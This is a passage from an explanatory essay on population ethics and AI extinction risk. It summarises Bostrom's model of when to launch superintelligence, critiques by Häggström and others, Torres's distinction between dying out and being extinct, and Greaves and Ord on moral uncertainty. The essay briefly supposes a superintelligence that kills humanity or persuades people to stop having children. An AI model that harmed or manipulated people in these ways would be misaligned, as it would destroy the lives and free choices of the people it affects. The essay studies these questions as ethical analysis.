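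Some generation must suffer this loss, because the universe will not support life forever. Delaying extinction therefore moves the loss to later people, most of whom would not otherwise have existed. Handfield concludes the reasons for delay are especially strong for whichever generation is near the end. If AI could cause extinction within a few decades, that generation would be ours. He also thinks impartial reasons will probably favour extinction eventually, because the longer the species lasts, the more likely it is to face conditions in which further lives would make the world worse.

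### Whether the survivors would rebuild

The comparison of Parfit's outcomes assumed that survivors of the 99% war would have as many descendants as people living in peace. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question this assumption, which they call Recovery. They grant that all good lives count equally, no matter when they occur, and ask what three standard models of fertility imply about a catastrophe that kills many people but not everyone.

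- If social norms determine family size, survivors have the same number of children each as they would have had anyway. A population that loses half its members stays half as large as it would otherwise have been.
- In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, so they grow richer and have more children until the population reaches its old limit.
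- In the Barro–Becker model, parents choose between having children and consuming more themselves. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes children easier to afford but also makes the time spent raising them more costly. The second effect can be stronger, in which case the population shrinks further.

The population clearly recovers only in the Malthusian model. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of the Barro–Becker model, a catastrophe that kills more than about 13% of people eventually reduces the population by a larger proportion than it killed. The effect is greatest when about 35% die, and the long-run proportional loss is then almost 2.4 times the immediate one.

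If the 99% loss in Parfit's comparison is permanent, the survivors will have 10 billion descendants instead of a trillion. On the total view, the 99% war then lowers the total by 4,989.6 billion units compared with peace, and extinction lowers it by only another 50.4 billion. The larger gap is now between peace and the 99% war, even though the ethical view is the same.

Economists generally think the Malthusian model does not describe modern fertility, because people have had fewer children as they became richer. The model could become relevant again if growth in machine labour eventually ran into limits on energy or land. But in that model, permanently increasing the supply of resources would also permanently increase the population, so preventing deaths would not be the only way to affect the long run.

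Alexandrie and Eden conclude that preventing extinction may not be uniquely cost-effective. Even if they are right, preventing extinction could still be extremely valuable. Their comparison assumes that policymakers already divide their spending so that an extra dollar protects current lives equally well whichever risk it is spent on. That seems doubtful for a risk as new as superintelligence, where an extra dollar might do much more or much less than elsewhere.

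### A model that counts only existing people

If only people alive today count, the number of descendants survivors have does not matter. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts this restriction and asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would most benefit existing people. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds with moral status and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

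Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence with the right aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If no one built it, everyone now alive would therefore still die eventually from other causes.

His simplest model has two options, launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, everyone would face the risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

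(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch raised their remaining years from 40 to only 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

This calculation gives extinction a score of 0 because everyone who exists now would be dead. It also gives 0 to a future in which everyone now alive has died but a trillion new people are flourishing, so it can't rank either future above the other.

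### When to launch

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, because safety research might reduce the risk while we wait. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. We can write r for −ln(1 − g), the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The yearly risk of death from other causes is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The launch time that gives existing people the most expected years of life is:

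t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, so r is about 0.0513. The number in brackets is then 1.57, and the best wait is 8.8 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to 32%. Existing people could then expect an average of about 774 more years, compared with 700 with an immediate launch and 40 with no launch.

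Changing one or two assumptions at a time in Bostrom's formulas gives the following results, all with a starting risk of 50%.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls 5% a year | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Risk falls 1% a year | None | 50% |
| Risk falls 90% a year | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 5% a year, with later years discounted at 3% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 5% a year, with life after launch twice as good | 8.5 years | 32% |
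| 5% a year, with both the discount and the doubled quality | 5.7 years | 37% |
| 5% a year, with the discount and life ten times as good | 0.5 years | 49% |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, waiting brings little benefit while people continue to die, and if it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest waits.

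Discounting means giving less weight to years further in the future. By itself, it favors a later launch, because most of the 1,400 years are far away while the risk of dying at launch is near. But if life after launch would be much better, an impatient person also wants the improvement to start soon. In the example, a 3% discount rate adds 6.5 years to the wait if quality of life stays the same, but shortens it by almost three years if quality of life doubles.

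The better life would be after launch, the earlier it is best to launch, but only up to a limit. With the 3% discount rate and 5% safety progress, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above 52%, however good life would become. When the reward is very large, the main aim is to live long enough to get it, and a short wait improves the odds.

Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less as their lives get longer. Few people would accept a coin toss that could either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He models this caution with a curve based on health economics studies and finds that it lengthens the best waiting times without changing the overall pattern. Applying the same curve to the simple model lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 93%.

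In a more realistic version, safety research speeds up once researchers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. A pause of months or a few years at that stage is often best, and reaching that stage sooner can even be worthwhile. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving development to less careful groups or to the military.

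### Priority to the worse off

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. In the same case, with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years does best with an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live another 60 does best with a launch in 14.7 years. Sick people are in a similar position to old people, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

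Some ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this would usually favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people tend to gain most from one. This depends partly on who counts as worse off. Old people are badly off if we count the years they have left, but well off if we count the years they have already had, in which case their interest in an early launch gets less weight.

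Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He also rejects the idea that about seventy years is a full life, after which more years add little. That idea would favour a much later launch, since a launch could kill the young before they reach seventy, while the old have already had their seventy years. Bostrom thinks extra years seem unappealing at that age mainly because old people now often suffer from illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

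### Objections to the model

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model counts existing people's welfare but largely ignores their preferences. Many people care whether humanity survives and whether they will have descendants. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this, but the general point does not depend on the number. An objective that counted only existing people's preferences could give great weight to a future without them, just as Mira, in an earlier example, cared about a forest that no one would see.

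Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks these wishes might roughly cancel out. This discussion covers only concern for people who are already alive. In a reply to critics, he agreed that people also have preferences about the world not ending, and said those preferences would need a separate analysis.

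Leaving out future people makes a large difference to the result. Suppose that, if humanity survives, a trillion later people will live for 80 years each, whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. That is 10,000 years of future life for each of the 8 billion people alive now. If we count those years equally, launching is better only when:

(1 − x) × 11,400 > 10,040

x < 12%

With 100 trillion later people instead, the break-even risk is about 0.14%. These figures assume humanity would otherwise be safe. If superintelligence would also protect us from pandemics or nuclear war, or allow many more people to live good lives, we could justify a higher risk. Even so, the simple model reaches 97% mainly because it leaves out later generations.

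The model also uses an average, which doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that we can interpret the risk as the expected fraction of people who would die. A critic used this to construct a parallel case in which launching superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so the simple model favours launching. Most people would find this appalling. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to prefer the certain death of 97% of people to a 97% chance of killing everyone, since the survivors could have descendants.

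Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching would increase life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that selecting people to kill may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but also to doubt that average life expectancy should decide the original case.

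A similar problem arises if only some people receive the new medicine. Suppose a successful launch would give 10% of people 1,400 years and leave everyone else with 40. The average would be 176 years, so the break-even risk would be 77%, although any risk would make nine people in ten worse off.

Other critics say that Bostrom gives too little attention to ways of extending life without superintelligence. Under his formula, if ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 400 years, the best wait in the earlier example would increase from 8.8 to 53 years. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would favour a much longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is.

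Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of people on Earth should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He worries that policymakers will treat the paper as advice, while Bostrom can answer critics by saying he was only working out what one perspective implies.

Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In his replies, he said he would not endorse the restriction to existing people as the whole of ethics. He sees it as one possible part of a more complex view and thinks it is useful to study the parts separately. This answers the charge that he has forgotten future generations, whose importance he stressed in earlier papers. It also means that nobody can use his launch dates directly, because they come from one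 part of ethics, which he thinks we may have to combine with others.

### Dying out and being extinct

Torres separates two questions that Bostrom's model combines. One is about Going Extinct, the process by which people die out. The other is about Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will, but there are three main positions on the state:

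- On equivalence views, the state is neither good nor bad, so extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it.
- On further-loss views, the state is bad as well, because it prevents future happiness or ends art, science and other things of value.
- On pro-extinctionist views, the state is better than continued human existence, though most people who hold such views still condemn killing as a way to reach it.

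If a superintelligence attacked humanity with drones or engineered pathogens, all three positions would normally count the killing as terrible. They disagree about a case in which it instead persuades everyone, by good arguments and without coercion, to have no children. On an equivalence view nothing bad has happened, on a further-loss view it may be one of the worst things that could happen, and on a pro-extinctionist view the result is an improvement. The case is hard to assess partly because a superintelligence might be so persuasive that we could not tell whether people had chosen freely.

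Torres also describes a superintelligence that kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Equivalence theorists may disagree with each other about this case, depending on whether they think death can harm a person who never experiences it. Bostrom's model implies that it can, since the model counts the years people lose.

Torres holds an equivalence view and doubts that superintelligence will cause extinction, but still thinks a catastrophe that kills everyone would be bad enough to justify strong efforts to prevent it. It would kill more than 8 billion people, and those who saw it coming might suffer further from knowing that no one would survive. Bostrom's model also counts only harms and benefits to people alive now, yet it can favour accepting a high risk of such a catastrophe, mainly because it includes the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. Two people who agree that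 Being Extinct is neutral could therefore still disagree about AI because they have different views of what it would do for medicine.

People who agree that we should prevent human extinction may also mean different things by "human". Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants with at least our moral status. Under such definitions, humanity might survive even if machines killed every member of our species. Whether the world they left would be empty depends on whether the machines have welfare. Even if they do not, Mogensen points out that human extinction caused by AI could leave a powerful technology in control of our region of the universe, so we could not assume that nothing good or bad would happen afterwards.

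### Weighing the views under uncertainty

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord favour maximising expected moral value when someone is unsure which of these views is right. This means weighting what is at stake on each view by the probability that the view is correct. They object to following the view she thinks most likely, because if that view had only a 10% chance of being correct, she might choose an option that she was 90% sure was much worse.

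Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If only existing people count, launching gains each of them an average of 0.5 × 1,400 − 40, or 660 years. On the total view, it also loses half of the expected future. Let F be the number of years of future life per existing person, and p the probability that the total view is correct. The expected value of launching, per existing person, is:

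660 − p × F/2

With a trillion later people, F is 10,000, and launching is worse if p is above 13.2%. With 100 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.13%. The total view can therefore determine whether launching is worse even if we are almost sure that the view is wrong, because so much more is at stake on that view.

Greaves and Ord show that this happens in a wide range of cases. On the average view, adding one person matters less as the rest of the population grows, while on the total view it always matters by the same amount. So in a large enough population, the total view outweighs the average view, however little confidence we have in the total view.

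This requires a way to compare amounts of value between theories. The comparison is fairly natural when one view counts everyone and the other counts only existing people, since both can give the same value to an extra year for someone alive now. It is harder with the total and average views. Suppose we can have either 4 people at a welfare of 50 or 16 people at 25. The average view favours the first by 25, and the total view favours the second by 200. But we could multiply all the average view's numbers by a million without changing which outcomes it ranks as better. Greaves and Ord assume that some method of comparison works, but they do not choose one.

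Strictly, the view that prevails in large populations may be a critical-level view. As before, someone unsure of the critical level acts as if it were the weighted average of the candidates, with the total view counting as a level of 0. If her average is 5.4, the trillion lives at 5 in the first example count as a loss of 400 billion units, and she ranks extinction above peace. Mogensen knows of no plausible critical-level view with a negative level, so uncertainty about the level can only raise the average above zero. Large future populations usually count against extinction, but they would count in its favour if most future lives were below that average.

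The main reply is to stop views from gaining influence just because they assign higher stakes. When theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues suggest rescaling the values each assigns to the available options so that they have the same variance, a measure of spread, under every theory. With only two options, the stakes are then equal under every view. If one view favours launching and the other opposes it, the choice follows the more probable view, however many people might live in the future.

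This rescaling keeps the average view from being outweighed, but it gives a view on which the options barely differ as much influence as one on which trillions of lives depend on the choice. It also depends on which options are available, so an AI that used it might reverse its ranking of two plans when a third became possible. Greaves and Ord recognise that some readers will reject expected moral value altogether because the total view dominates, and they have some sympathy with those readers.

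Their analysis also leaves out theories with incomplete rankings, because it is unclear how to combine them with the others. A view on which survival and extinction are exactly equally good contributes 0 to the sum, but a view on which they are incomparable contributes no number. An AI that took neutrality about adding people seriously would need another rule for weighing it against the total view.
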